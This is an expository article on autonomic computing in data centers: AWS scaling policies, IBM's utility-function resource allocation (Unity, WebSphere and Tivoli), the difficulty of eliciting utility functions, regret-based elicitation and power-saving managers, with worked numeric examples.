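Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, offers both targets and threshold rules for its virtual servers. With target tracking, the operator can write a complete policy by naming a measurement and a number. In one example from the AWS guide, these are average processor use and 50. Step scaling is an action policy, in which the operator specifies how much capacity to add or remove for each range of readings. AWS's *StepAdjustment* requires that the ranges neither overlap nor leave gaps, which prevents two common problems with rules, at least within a single policy.

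Suppose an operator writes these steps: add one instance when processor use is from 50% up to 60%, two from 60% up to 70%, and four at 70% or above. If use reaches 75%, the two methods would respond as follows, assuming that target tracking calculates in simple proportion:

| Instances running | Step scaling | Resulting use | Target of 50% | Resulting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | adds 4 | 25% | adds 1 | 50% |
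| 20 | adds 4 | 62.5% | adds 10 | 50% |

With step scaling, the operator can read the next action from the policy but has to calculate its effect, which depends on how many instances are already running. Under target tracking, the operator knows roughly where processor use should settle but not how many instances that will take. Small groups may settle some way from the target because the system adds only whole instances. If the calculation calls for 1.5 more, it adds two, according to AWS's *Target tracking scaling policies for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* (2025).

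Target tracking also gives the operator less influence over how the system reaches the target. AWS creates the alarms that trigger each change, may alter them later, and tells customers not to edit them. In its documentation, AWS suggests step scaling to customers who want "greater control".

The trading site's operator cares about response time, but neither the 75% nor the 50% target is a target for response time. AWS excludes request latency, the time a request takes, as a target because it does not change in proportion to the number of instances. In the late-morning figures, for example, the site averages 4.3 seconds with one server. The proportional formula would give 4.3/2 = 2.15 servers, rounded up to three, although two are enough.

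The operator therefore has to translate the goal into processor use. Under the queueing formula above, responses average two seconds when the servers are about 59% busy, so the operator would choose 59% as the target. Now suppose a software update increases the time for a request on an idle server from 0.81 seconds to one second. At 59% use, responses would then average about 2.4 seconds, so the site would be too slow even though the autoscaler was meeting its target.

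## Utility functions: how a statement of value becomes an allocation of servers

With a utility function, the operator states only how much different response times are worth. The manager translates response times into processor use and repeats the translation as conditions change.

The idea of allocating computers by value is older than autonomic computing. Walsh and colleagues traced it to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland proposed a market in which users would bid for computer time. Sutherland's bidders had to know what an hour of computer time was worth to them, and later schemes also attached value directly to resources. Walsh and colleagues instead wanted operators to assign value to what they or their customers care about, such as response time, and let the software work out what a server was worth.

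### Four steps from value to servers

In the 2011 talk, Kephart divided this work into four steps: elicit, model, transform and optimize. The three-server data center can illustrate them, again with invented figures.

The operator supplies a utility function U(S), where S is the service level. Suppose the trading site is worth $600 an hour when responses average one second or less. Each additional second reduces that value by $120, so the site is worth nothing at six seconds. The batch job is worth $100 an hour for every server it has. Kephart listed service contracts, simple templates and questions about preferences as sources for such a function.

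The manager's **performance model** predicts the service level. The queueing formula gave 4.3 seconds for the late morning with one trading server, 1.4 with two and 1.1 with three. A model can also come from experiments or machine learning. In *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (2005), Tesauro, Das and colleagues compared learned estimates of what servers are worth with estimates from queueing theory.

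The manager transforms the utility function by substituting the predictions into it. Two servers give a response time of 1.4 seconds, which is worth 600 − 0.4 × 120 = $552 an hour. One server is worth $204 an hour and three are worth $588. Utility is now expressed in terms of the number of servers instead of response time.

**Optimize.** The arbiter adds the value of the batch job's servers and chooses the division with the highest total. The table gives the totals in dollars an hour for the four levels of demand used earlier:

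| Demand | 0 trading, 3 batch | 1 trading, 2 batch | 2 trading, 1 batch | 3 trading, 0 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 300 | **752** | 700 | 600 |
| Late morning | 300 | 404 | **652** | 588 |
| Afternoon | 300 | 200 | 508 | **540** |
| Peak | 300 | 200 | 100 | **360** |

Early in the morning, when either one or two trading servers would meet the goal, the utility function ranks one server higher, because a second would add $48 to the trading site's value but reduce the batch job's by $100. It also ranks all four divisions of the servers in the afternoon and at the peak, when none of them meets the goal.

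In Kephart's second example, a manager controls both processor capacity and the rate of backups, using a utility function that covers response time and how much recent work a failure could destroy. When demand rose from 0.002 to 0.05 on Kephart's scale, the best processor allocation rose from 2.49 to 8.58 and the best backup rate from 0.875 to 2.053, although the operator's utility function stayed the same. The highest utility the manager could reach fell by about half, from 152.7 to 75.9, because heavier demand left it with worse options.

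### The three equations

Walsh and colleagues expressed the same steps in three equations and divided the work between the application managers and the resource arbiter. Their letters differ from Calinescu's, in which S stood for the readings a manager cannot change:

- S is the service level, such as average response time.
- D is the current demand, and D′ is a forecast of demand.
- C is the group of settings that the application manager controls.
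- R is an amount of resources, and Rₜ is the amount the application has now.
- U(S, D) is the value of service level S when demand is D.
- S(C, R, D) is the performance model's prediction of the service level.

Any of S, D, C and R can be a list of numbers, for instance one response time for each class of customer. The application manager chooses its settings with this equation:

```
C* = argmax_C  U( S(C, Rₜ, D), D )
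```

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression after it as large as possible. C* is therefore the group of settings whose predicted service level is worth the most, given the resources the manager already has.

Walsh and colleagues illustrated this choice with Gold and Silver customers who share the same servers. If the manager admits Silver requests more slowly, Gold customers get faster responses while Silver customers wait longer. For a fixed number of servers, the best combinations of the two response times form a curve, and the manager looks for the point on that curve with the highest utility. The researchers derived this example from a hypothetical queueing model and had not yet built it into the prototype.

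The application manager also has to tell the arbiter what more or fewer servers would be worth. It calculates a value curve, written Û (pronounced "U-hat"):

```
Û(R) = max_C  U( S(C, R, D′), D′ )
```

Here "max" returns the highest value, whereas "argmax" returned the settings that produce it. The manager repeats the calculation for every amount R it might receive, each time assuming it will tune its settings as well as possible. It uses forecast demand because moving a server takes minutes, and demand may change in that time. Chess and colleagues described the exchange as a question from the arbiter about how well the application would do with each number of units from 0 to N.

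The arbiter then combines the curves:

```
R* = argmax_R  Σᵢ Ûᵢ(Rᵢ)   subject to   Σᵢ Rᵢ = R̄
```

Each application has a number i, Rᵢ is the amount that application i receives, and R̄ is the total amount available. Σᵢ means a sum over all applications. R* is therefore the division of the available resources with the highest total value.

An arbiter dividing three servers between two applications has only four allocations to compare, but there are about ten million ways to divide 20 identical servers among ten applications. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Walsh and colleagues noted, however, that many standard optimization programs can handle it.

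The arbiter never receives a response time or a description of the software that an application runs. An operator can therefore add a new type of application without changing the arbiter, provided the application's manager can produce a value curve. In Unity, the operator entered the function U through a web page that saved it in the policy repository, and the software calculated everything else.

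### The Unity experiment

Walsh and colleagues tested the arrangement on the prototype data center. One machine ran the arbiter and both application managers, and three other servers were available for the applications. Each request to the trading application opened a login page, retrieved a randomly chosen customer's portfolio and displayed its current value. A statistical model of web traffic reset the demand about every five seconds to reproduce the bursts of a real site. The batch job's service level was the number of servers it had.

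The researchers built the performance model beforehand by measuring average response time at several levels of demand with one, two and three servers. They measured each point for 15 minutes and interpolated linearly between points. During the run, they held the application's settings constant and used current demand as the forecast. The run therefore tested how well the arbiter divided servers, but not the tuning and forecasting that the equations also cover.

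For trading, they used a sigmoid utility function, an S-shaped curve that stays near its maximum, drops steeply and then stays near zero. The maximum was about 1,000, and the drop was centered near 30 milliseconds. They published the curve as a plot, but this formula has a similar shape, with an invented steepness:

```
U = 1000 / (1 + e^(S − 30))
```

With the response time S in milliseconds, the utility is 993 at S = 25, 500 at S = 30 and 7 at S = 35. The batch job's utility rose with its number of servers, on a plot whose scale ended at 300.

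The run lasted 575 seconds. Walsh and colleagues marked six moments with the letters a to f, and the table covers the first five:

| Moment | What happened | Trading servers | Batch servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Demand was low, and one server gave trading a utility of nearly 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| a | Demand rose, and trading needed at least two servers for a high utility | 2 | 1 |
| b | Response time jumped briefly although demand had not risen | 2 | 1 |
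| Just after c | Demand rose so far that even three servers gave trading no utility | 0 | 3 |
| d | Demand fell from its peak, and three servers were again worth nearly 1,000 to trading | 3 | 0 |
| e | Demand had continued to fall | 1 | 2 |

The jump at b came from Java's garbage collection, which pauses a program to free memory. The jump ended too soon to cause a reallocation. A threshold rule that checked every measurement might have moved a server in response.

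At peak demand, the arbiter took every server away from the trading application. The following figures show why. They assume that trading would average 38 milliseconds with three servers and be much slower with fewer, and that the batch job gains 100 from each server:

| Trading servers | Batch servers | Trading utility | Batch utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 300 | **300** |
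| 1 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each server left with trading would lower total utility by 100 without raising trading's own utility. The result is the same for any batch utility curve that rises with each added server. Trading's maximum utility was more than three times the batch job's, but a high maximum does not give an application priority when the application cannot get near it.

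A rule that adds a server to trading above 30 milliseconds would instead have given trading the third server and kept it there, because the rule doesn't release servers while responses are slow. Customers would have received answers in 38 milliseconds, and the batch job would have stopped. If the operator had also included the earlier batch rule, the servers would probably have started moving back and forth again.

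None of the four divisions would have met a goal of 30 milliseconds, although a manager that tried to come as close to it as possible would have kept all three servers on trading. Walsh and colleagues did not run a rule-based or goal-based manager on the same demand, so this comparison is inferred from how such policies work.

The arbiter's choice was correct according to the utility function, but it may not have been sensible. The function depended only on response time and gave practically the same value to an answer after 38 milliseconds as to no answer at all. A person waiting for a web page would barely notice a 38-millisecond delay but would notice that the site was down. In the earlier dollar example, the trading site kept its servers at the peak because its value declined gradually.

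At the last marked moment, f, the researchers used the policy repository to move the center of the sigmoid from 30 to 40 milliseconds. The trading manager recalculated its value curve, which now showed high utility with fewer servers. Even at the next peak in demand, three servers were enough to give trading some utility. In the illustrative figures, a response time of 38 milliseconds would now be worth 881, and giving trading all three servers would produce the highest total instead of the lowest.

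The researchers made this change without editing the arbiter or the performance model. Changing 30 to 40 in a rule would have been just as quick, but the operator would then have had to check again whether the rules could trigger each other.

The run provides limited evidence because it covered only one short period and two applications, and its model was based on measurements taken in advance on the same machines. Walsh and colleagues acknowledged that tables of measurements would be impractical for more complex systems. Their equations also left out the value lost while a server is changing applications.

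### From Unity to two IBM products

In *Towards Commercialization of Utility-based Resource Allocation* (2006), Das, Kephart and colleagues described how they put Unity's methods into two products that IBM already sold. WebSphere Extended Deployment, which ran web applications on a group of servers, served as the application manager. Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which installed software on servers and moved them between groups, served as the arbiter. IBM told customers that WebSphere could request more servers from Tivoli when the existing ones could not meet business goals.

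*Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* (Kephart and Das, 2007) describes reconciling the products' different objectives as the main challenge of commercialization. WebSphere already used a kind of utility function. Instead of drawing a curve, its operators entered a target response time and an importance value for each class of customer, with lower numbers meaning greater importance. One of Kephart's 2005 slides shows Gold customers with a target of 150 milliseconds and an importance of 1, and Silver customers with a target of 250 milliseconds and an importance of 50.

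Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues (2006), in *Experience with Collaborating Managers*, gave the formula that WebSphere built from these entries:

```
U = (τ − p) / τ                        if p ≤ τ
U = (τ − p) / τ × (100 − z) / 99       if p > τ
```

Here τ is the target, p is the predicted response time and z is the importance value. Utility is zero at the target, positive for faster service and negative for slower. If both classes are 20% late, Gold has a utility of −0.20 and Silver about −0.10. WebSphere tried to raise the lowest utility of any class, so it would help Gold first. Silver would have to be about 40% late for its utility to be as low as Gold's.

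Tivoli allocated servers to minimize the probability that any application would breach its target. For each application, it needed an estimate of the probability of a breach with each possible number of servers. It generally left an application's allocation unchanged while the estimate was between 0.35 and 0.65. Above that range the application was likely to gain a server, and below it the application might lose one.

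In the 2011 talk, Kephart described three stages in bringing the products together:

1. WebSphere stated its need as processor speed, for example 300 million cycles a second. A component called the objective analyzer converted this speed into probabilities of breach for Tivoli. In Kephart's view, Tivoli could not make well-founded decisions on this basis. A required speed gives no indication of how much harm a smaller amount would do.
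2. WebSphere gained an interface that reported the utility of different numbers of servers. The objective analyzer converted these utilities into probabilities, so Tivoli itself could stay as it was.
3. The researchers modified Tivoli to use the utilities directly, which removed the conversion.

IBM chose this approach partly because the two products had different release schedules. Kephart also warned that abrupt changes to established products could alienate existing customers.

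The second stage's method of converting utilities into probabilities was ingenious but somewhat arbitrary. According to Whalley and colleagues, WebSphere supplied utilities for five server counts: the current number, and one or two more or fewer. The analyzer fitted a smooth curve to them and found the point where utility was zero. It assigned that point a probability of 0.65, the top of Tivoli's range, and assigned 0.35 to a point slightly further along, where the application was comfortably meeting its target. It then drew an S-shaped curve through both. The 0.65 came from the limits of Tivoli's range, but an operator who saw it on Tivoli's screen could easily have taken it for a forecast based on past breaches.

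Whalley and colleagues tested the second-stage arrangement on four servers with a response-time target of 400 milliseconds. In one test, two servers handled a load that rose in steps from 45 to 60 clients. At 60 clients the response time exceeded the target, and about 40 seconds later Tivoli recommended a third server. The researchers had set Tivoli to require a person's approval, which came after another 105 seconds. Preparing the server took more than four minutes, after which responses were fast enough again.

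In another test, two groups had two servers each and there were no spares. When demand on one group rose, Tivoli calculated that moving a server from the other would reduce the sum of their probabilities of breach. The server began work in its new group about ten minutes after demand rose. Removing it from one group and installing it in the other took eight of those minutes.

The researchers also let the system run overnight without human approval, as the number of clients varied between 15 and 100. The allocation followed demand with a delay of about five minutes.

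These delays made oscillation possible even without threshold rules. While WebSphere adapted to a new server, its utility estimates fluctuated, which could have triggered another move. The objective analyzer therefore stopped passing on new estimates for a set period after each change, two minutes in these tests, and instead sent Tivoli a default curve that favoured the current allocation. Tivoli could still take a server away if another group badly needed one.

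### The case for utility functions

Kephart and Das advocated utility functions as a "principled, practical, and general" way to represent objectives. By "principled", the IBM researchers meant that a manager has a consistent basis for choosing when objectives compete. Kephart described an experiment in saving electricity on nine web servers. The manager's utility was 1 if response times met the contract and 0 if they did not, minus a small amount for each watt of power:

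```
U = U(response time) − ε × power
```

The first part of this formula is a goal policy in numerical form. The second part, in which ε is the price of a watt, ranks states that meet the goal. In quiet periods, the manager ran as few as five of the nine servers. Under its control, the system used 21% less power on a Thursday and Friday than one with every server on, without breaking the contract. Kephart expected average savings of 27% over a full week, since demand was lower at weekends.

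A related experiment compared three utility functions: one for always meeting the contract, one for maximizing performance and one that allowed 10% worse performance in return for 10% less power. The choice of function had a large effect on the results, which supports the claim that an operator can change a system's behavior by changing its utility function. However, the manager in the nine-server experiment also needed extra rules. It kept a few more servers on than the formula called for, because starting one took several minutes, and it followed rules of thumb to avoid switching servers on and off too often.

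Walsh and colleagues saw continual improvement as a second advantage. In the evening, the goal policy left two servers on trading although one was enough. A manager with the dollar utility function would return the second server to the batch job, raising the total from $700 to $752 an hour.

But if the server takes five minutes to switch, the site loses value at $48 an hour during that time and the batch job gains nothing. The move produces a net gain only if demand stays low for about ten minutes. A manager that ignores this loss, as Unity's did, would move the server even when demand was about to rise again.

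The third argument is that a common unit lets managers cooperate without understanding one another's work. The arbiter could compare a trading site with a batch job because their value curves used the same scale. Chess and colleagues added that a whole system's utility function can sometimes be the sum of its parts' functions. High-level goals and rules, by contrast, may not translate naturally or automatically into instructions for each component.

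The comparison is fair only if the units represent the same thing everywhere. Money meets this condition if operators state values honestly. WebSphere's scale was less suitable because utility could not exceed 1 for any class, and the importance value mattered only when service was late. Two applications that were both 20% faster than their targets therefore had equal utilities, even if one earned a hundred times as much as the other.

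Adding up the values is also valid only if they are independent, as Walsh and colleagues assumed. Suppose the batch job calculates risk limits that the trading site needs before it can accept orders the next morning. An hour of batch work is worth much more if the job would otherwise miss the deadline, and the trading site's value depends on whether the job finishes. Two separate curves cannot represent that connection, and the arbiter could not detect it.

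## The difficulty of stating a utility function correctly

The IBM researchers who promoted utility functions expected operators to find them hard to write. Walsh and colleagues called them the natural way to represent value, but ended their paper by warning that people will often struggle to express their utility for the parts of a large system. They asked for carefully designed interfaces and for elicitation, finding out what someone values by asking questions or offering choices. A year later Kephart wrote that utility functions "will not be truly useful" until such interfaces and algorithms exist.

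Mistakes in a utility function are serious because, as Kephart noted, high-level policies affect a system more than low-level controls do. A wrong threshold in a rule affects only the cases that the rule covers, while a wrong value for response time in a utility function affects every decision in which the manager weighs response time against something else.

### What an operator has to quantify

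Huebscher and McCann wrote that the major problem with utility functions is that they can be "extremely hard to ...", because the operator must put a number on every aspect that should influence the decision. The dollar function for the three servers covered only response time and the number of batch servers. The operator of a real trading site might also care about failed orders, security, lost data and electricity. If the function omits one of these, the manager treats it as worth nothing.

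Some of the qualities that a utility function might cover have no agreed measure. Kephart hoped that a single function could cover self-healing, self-configuration and self-protection along with performance, so that a manager could find the best compromise among them. He added that this presumes reasonable metrics, and noted in the same paper that benchmarks for those three abilities were largely lacking. If operators cannot measure how well a system is protected, they can hardly say how much a small improvement would be worth.

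In *Enabling Policy-Driven Self-Management for Enterprise-Scale Systems*, Kumar, Cooper and colleagues drew on work with Delta Air Lines. They concluded that for a system as large as the airline's Passenger Information Delivery System, it may be very hard to find a function that represents how good a configuration is. One reason they gave was that it may be impossible to model mathematically every factor that affects the system. The system supplies booking, gate and flight data to check-in counters, gate agents and airport displays. By Delta's estimate it processes about 9.5 billion events a year, and hundreds of variables describe its state. Its goals include adding no more than a second of delay and supporting 3,000 simultaneous requests for stored data. These can conflict, because serving more requests may push the delay over a second.

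This objection combines the difficulty of modelling the system with the difficulty of stating what people want from it. The performance model relates the hundreds of variables to one another, and a manager that plans from a goal policy needs such a model too. The utility function only has to cover the results that people care about. In the simplified version of the airline system that Kumar and colleagues used to illustrate their own method, only the delay and the number of clients served determine whether a state is acceptable. The operator would have to say how much extra delay is acceptable in return for serving another hundred clients.

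Stating a utility function correctly is still difficult, partly because the priorities of the system's clients change with the time and the mode of operation. A value that is right on an ordinary morning may be wrong during a snowstorm, when airline gate agents are rebooking thousands of passengers. The function then needs different values for different situations, which someone has to anticipate, just as the writer of a rule set does. Kumar and colleagues chose rules that the system learns and revises. Each rule has a confidence value, and the manager applies the rule only if that value reaches a threshold the administrator sets.

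### One hot sensor or ten

A utility function can go wrong even when it has only two attributes. In his 2011 talk, Kephart described an attempt to balance energy against temperature in a data center. Cooling can account for about half of a data center's energy consumption, because operators tend to overcool. Suppose the operator wants to use as little energy as possible while keeping every part of the room below a temperature limit. Kephart's first function multiplied two parts:

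```
U(E, T) = U_E(E) × U_T(T)
```

U_E is the money saved on energy compared with a baseline. U_T is 1 if the temperature is below the limit everywhere and 0 otherwise.

No manager can measure the temperature everywhere, so it relies on sensors. With ten sensors, each reading scores 1 if it is below the limit and 0 if it is above, and the utility is the product of the ten scores. Kephart compared case A, in which all ten readings are above the limit, with case B, in which only the tenth is. Both cases have a utility of zero, although most administrators would prefer case B.

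The tie could have serious consequences. If one sensor sits beside a faulty machine, its reading may stay above the limit at every fan speed. Every fan speed then has a utility of zero, including one that lets the other nine sensors overheat. The temperature part of the function is a goal in numerical form, so it fails in the same way as the two-condition goal for the three servers in the afternoon.

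Kephart's solution was to replace each sensor's sudden step with a gradual one:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Tmax − T)))
```

Tmax is the limit, T is the sensor's reading, and α determines how steep the step is. With Kephart's value of α = 2, a sensor one degree over the limit scores 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the other nine are cool, they score almost 1 each and the product is also about 0.12. If all ten are one degree over, the product is 0.12 to the tenth power, or about 6 in ten billion, so case B now ranks far above case A.

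The softer step also changes other rankings. The table below uses a limit of 80.6°F, as Kephart did in one calculation, and an assumed reading of 75°F for a cool sensor. The last column applies the soft step only to the hottest sensor, an option Kephart also used.

| Readings of the ten sensors | Hard step, scores multiplied | Soft step, scores multiplied | Soft step, hottest sensor only |
|---|---|---|---|
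| All one degree below the limit | 1 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Nine cool, one 0.4 degrees above | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Nine cool, one a full degree above | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All one degree above | 0 | 0.0000000006 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the soft scores ranks a room that exceeds the limit at one sensor (0.31) above a room that stays within it at all ten (0.28). An operator who took the limit seriously would rank them the other way. The score also depends on the number of sensors. If the operator installed ten more, and all twenty were one degree below the limit, the score would fall from 0.28 to 0.08 although the room was no warmer. Using only the hottest sensor solves both problems, but a room with one hot sensor would then tie again with a room with ten.

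Multiplying by the energy saving causes a further problem. Kephart's calculation measured savings against a baseline of two air conditioners running at full speed, so that setting saves nothing and its utility is zero however cool the room is. Suppose that on a hot day only full speed keeps every sensor below the limit. With the hard step, this safe setting ties at zero with every setting that overheats the room. With the soft step applied to the hottest sensor, a setting that leaves that sensor one degree too hot but saves $5,000 a year has a utility of about $600, so the manager would choose it over the safe one. The operator could pick a more wasteful baseline so that every setting saved something, but this could also change how the other settings rank.

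### Temperature as a cost

Kephart's alternative was to add the two parts. Both then have to be in the same unit, dollars a year, so the temperature part becomes the cost of wearing out equipment:

```
U(E, T) = U_E(E) + U_T(T)
U_T(T)  = Σᵢ Cᵢ × (1/L₀ − 1/L(Tᵢ))
```

Cᵢ is the purchase price of device i, L₀ is its normal lifetime in years, and L(Tᵢ) is its lifetime if it always runs at temperature Tᵢ. A $200 disk that lasts five years costs $40 a year. If heat shortens its life to four years, it costs $50 a year, so the heat has a utility of −$10. Ten such disks have a utility of −$100. One hot device therefore ranks above ten under the additive form, without any adjustment. The baseline no longer matters either, because changing it adds the same amount to every setting's utility.

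Kephart described the multiplicative form as suited to an administrator who wants to minimize energy use subject to a temperature constraint. The additive form suits one who weighs energy costs against equipment costs, and it will accept almost any temperature if the electricity saved is worth enough. Before choosing numbers, the administrator has to decide whether excessive heat is forbidden or merely expensive. Kephart called elicitation "not trivial" in this case, and his group tried several functions of both kinds. The best fan speeds depended on which function was used.

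The additive form also requires the operator to know how heat affects the lifetime of the equipment, which they may not. Kephart found "widely different reports" of this effect. According to figures from the disk manufacturer Seagate, a rise of 35°C cuts a drive's lifetime to a quarter, while Google reported little deterioration until 40°C.

This disagreement could change what the manager should do. Suppose a data center has 1,000 of the $200 disks and could save $5,000 a year in electricity by running them 5°C warmer, which would still keep them below 40°C. If Seagate's reduction applies at the same percentage for every degree, the disks would last 4.1 years instead of five. Replacing them would cost about $8,800 more a year, so the manager should keep the room cool. If Google's report is right, the disks would last about as long as before, and the manager should let the room warm up. The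 operator has the same values in both cases. Someone reading the finished function would see a cost for each temperature but not which report it came from.

Even with a correct lifetime curve, the formula would account only for the price of a new disk. It has no term for the service interruptions or data loss that a failing disk can also cause.

### How accurate the numbers must be

A utility function can contain large errors and still put the best option first, because a manager uses it only to compare the available options.

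The three-server example can test this. Suppose the operator understates the trading site's value by 30% at every response time and values the batch job correctly. The table compares the manager's choices with those it would have made with the right values, and the last column gives the loss according to the right values:

| Demand | Trading servers, right values | Trading servers, understated values | Loss per hour |
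|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| Late morning | 2 | 2 | $0 |
| Afternoon | 3 | 2 | $32 |
| Peak | 3 | 0 | $60 |

At two of the four levels of demand, the error makes no difference. In the afternoon it costs $32 out of a possible $540. A moderate error usually changes the choice only when two options are close in value, and then the wrong choice costs little.

At the peak, however, the same error takes the trading site offline. The dollar function gives a loss of $60 an hour, but it has no term for customers who find the site down and never return. An operator can use rough numbers safely only if the function includes everything important.

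### Asking for a few values instead of the whole function

Elicitation research offers a way to act on a utility function that is only partly known. *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2003) applied it to dividing resources in a data center. In this method, a resource arbiter queries each application manager about how much a certain amount of resources would be worth to it. Both are software components, and no person answers any of the queries.

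The method addresses the difficulty of computing the value curves that Unity's application managers sent to the arbiter. Boutilier and colleagues pointed out that in a complex system, computing even one point on such a curve can require a long optimization combined with simulation, and that the whole curve changes with demand. The human work is already done, because customer contracts specify the payment or penalty for each service level.

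The arbiter assumes that additional resources never make an application worse off. If it knows what one server and three servers are worth, the value of two must lie between those figures. It then chooses a division by minimax regret. The regret of a division is the value lost by choosing it when another would have been better. The arbiter calculates the largest regret that each division could have, given everything it does not yet know, and chooses the division for which this worst case is smallest:

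```
MR(a) = max over a′ and u of  [ V(a′, u) − V(a, u) ]
a*    = argmin_a  MR(a)
```

Here a is a division of the resources, a′ is any alternative, and u is a set of value curves, one for each application, that fits the answers so far. V is the total value of a division, MR is its maximum regret, and a* is the division the arbiter chooses. The arbiter does not need to know which curves are more likely, information that Boutilier and colleagues considered hard to obtain.

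For example, in the late morning of the three-server example, the arbiter already has the value of each batch server ($100 an hour) and the value of the trading site with no servers ($0) and with three ($588). It then queries the application manager once, for the value of two trading servers, and the manager returns $552.

| Trading servers | Possible total before | Maximum regret before | Possible total after | Maximum regret after |
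|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 | $488 | $300 | $452 |
| 1 | $200 to $788 | $488 | $200 to $752 | $452 |
| 2 | $100 to $688 | $488 | $652 | **$100** |
| 3 | $588 | **$200** | $588 | $164 |

Before the question, the arbiter would give the site all three servers. At worst, one server would have been worth the full $588 to the site, and the best division would have yielded $788, which is $200 more than the arbiter's choice. After the question, the arbiter gives the site two servers. This is the best division, but that is not yet certain, because one trading server might be worth as much as $552. If a possible loss of $100 an hour is acceptable, the arbiter can stop. Otherwise it queries the value of one server, and the answer, $204, reduces the possible loss, or regret, to zero.

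With only three servers, the arbiter saves just one question. The saving is more useful when resources can be divided finely. In the strategy used by Boutilier and colleagues, the arbiter first asked each manager for its value with no resources, with all of them and at two random points in between. In each later round, it identified its best current division and the alternative that gave that division its maximum regret. It then asked each manager about the midpoint of the range that contained one of those two allocations.

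They simulated systems with three and with four application managers, each serving two classes of customers under contracts that paid well if response time stayed below a threshold and nothing if it went above. In their published sample runs, maximum regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of questions, but much more slowly when the arbiter asked about random amounts or split every range in half. Because these were individual runs, they show that well-chosen questions can help, but not how much on average.

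Boutilier and colleagues also proved that if every application's value jumps suddenly at some unknown amount of resources, no finite number of questions can guarantee a regret below half of the largest value any one application could have. Splitting every range in half reaches this limit after at most 2n(n − 1) questions to each of n managers, or 24 each for four managers. The limit need not apply when resources come in whole units, such as servers, because the arbiter can eventually ask about every amount.

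Calculating regret was so slow that, with more than four managers, Boutilier and colleagues found it impractical to ask each one more than 15 questions. *New Approaches to Optimization and Utility Elicitation in Autonomic Computing* (Patrascu, Boutilier and colleagues, 2005) introduced a significantly faster algorithm and reported near-optimal divisions from very little information, which again came from software components.

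### Questions for a person

A system can also use regret to choose which questions to ask people. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues developed a method for problems such as configuring a product to suit a customer whose preferences are only partly known. The customer answers only yes-or-no questions about whether a number in the utility function is above a certain value. The operator of the trading site might be asked, "Is cutting the response time from three seconds to two worth more than $100 an hour?" Many people could answer that even if they couldn't say that the right figure is $120.

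This would make the numbers easier to supply, but the method assumes the structure of the utility function is already known. In the cooling example, the structure was the difficult part, and yes-or-no questions about the steepness of the temperature step would not have helped Kephart's group decide whether to multiply or add.

Regret also measures only the possible harm from questions that nobody has asked, because the calculation treats the answers already given as correct. If an operator overestimates the value of fast responses, the maximum regret can fall to zero while the manager keeps making serious mistakes.

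A fixed template, such as WebSphere's target and importance value for each class of customer, needs even fewer answers from the operator. But WebSphere's designers had already made the remaining judgments, including that importance would count only when service was late. An operator who disagreed could not correct this by changing either number.

Kephart wrote in 2005 that the usefulness of utility functions depended on better interfaces, but researchers gave the human side of the problem little attention. In a June 2011 keynote reviewing the decade since IBM launched autonomic computing, he sorted highly cited papers by subject and found that the study of human interaction had never been common and "became extinct in 2006".

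Ten years later Kephart announced a more fundamental criticism of his own approach. In the abstract of a keynote, *Viewing Autonomic Computing through the Lens of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he recalled having advocated utility functions combined with system models and optimization, and promised to attack the idea "as being fundamentally flawed". The abstract does not identify the flaw, so it is unclear whether he meant the difficulty of stating values or something else. As a remedy he proposed AI assistants that help people in business analyze data and make decisions, and that respond to pointing and facial expressions as well as speech. He subtitled the talk "A Self-Debate" and said it would end in a "happy union" of the two ideas, which suggests that he wanted to repair utility-based management rather than abandon it.

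## Why a utility function does not tell the operator what the system will do

Even if an operator gets past these difficulties and writes a utility function that matches their values exactly, they may be unable to predict how many servers will be running at noon, because the function only ranks outcomes. To choose an action, the manager also needs a performance model, a forecast of demand and a way of searching the available settings, none of which the operator wrote. The manager's designers usually add a few rules of their own, and other managers may be adjusting the same machines.

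Most of the evidence comes from IBM researchers, who measured power, response times and utility. They did not test whether operators could predict the results, so conclusions about what an operator could have foreseen are inferred from how each system worked.

### More clients, fewer servers

Das, Kephart and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomic Multi-Agent Management of Power and Performance in Data Centers*, described a manager that saved electricity by switching off web servers. Their prototype had three servers that solved systems of equations on request, and a fourth that distributed the requests and always stayed on. The utility function combined average response time in milliseconds (RT) with total power in watts:

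```
U = 1000 / (1 + e^(0.01 × (RT − 1000))) − 1.2 × power
```

The first part is close to 1,000 for fast responses, 500 at the target of one second and close to zero for slow ones. (The paper prints it with a sign error that would reward slow responses, but its text makes the intention clear.)

A program called the policy generator calculated the best number of servers in advance. To give it a performance model, the researchers ran the system with one, two and three servers under varying load and fitted quadratic curves to the measurements. The result was a set of rules:

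| Clients using the system | Servers to power on |
|---|---|
| fewer than 17 | 1 |
| 17 to 33 | 2 |
| 34 to 56 | 3 |
| more than 57 | 1 |

Few people reading the utility function would expect the last rule. Unity's arbiter withdrew servers at peak demand for a similar reason, but those servers went to another application, whereas here they are switched off. Suppose the second and third servers use 200 watts each, an invented figure, and together reduce utility by 480. If three servers answer in 1,000 milliseconds, the first part of the function adds 500, slightly more than the power use subtracts. At 1,050 milliseconds it adds only 378, so the manager achieves higher utility by switching two servers off and letting responses become very slow.

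Das and colleagues had no measurements above 56 clients, so the last rule depends on extending the fitted curves. A slightly different curve could have moved the switch to 60 clients, even if the operator's values stayed the same.

But the table is also the best answer to the complaint about predictability. An operator can read the four rules before starting the manager and object to the last one. They can also see from the utility function that this rule exists because slow service never scores below zero, while every watt used lowers the score. They could then add a penalty for very slow responses and recalculate the table. Without the function, "more than 57 clients, one server" would look like a typing error, and if a former colleague had written the rule by hand, there might be no way to find out its purpose.

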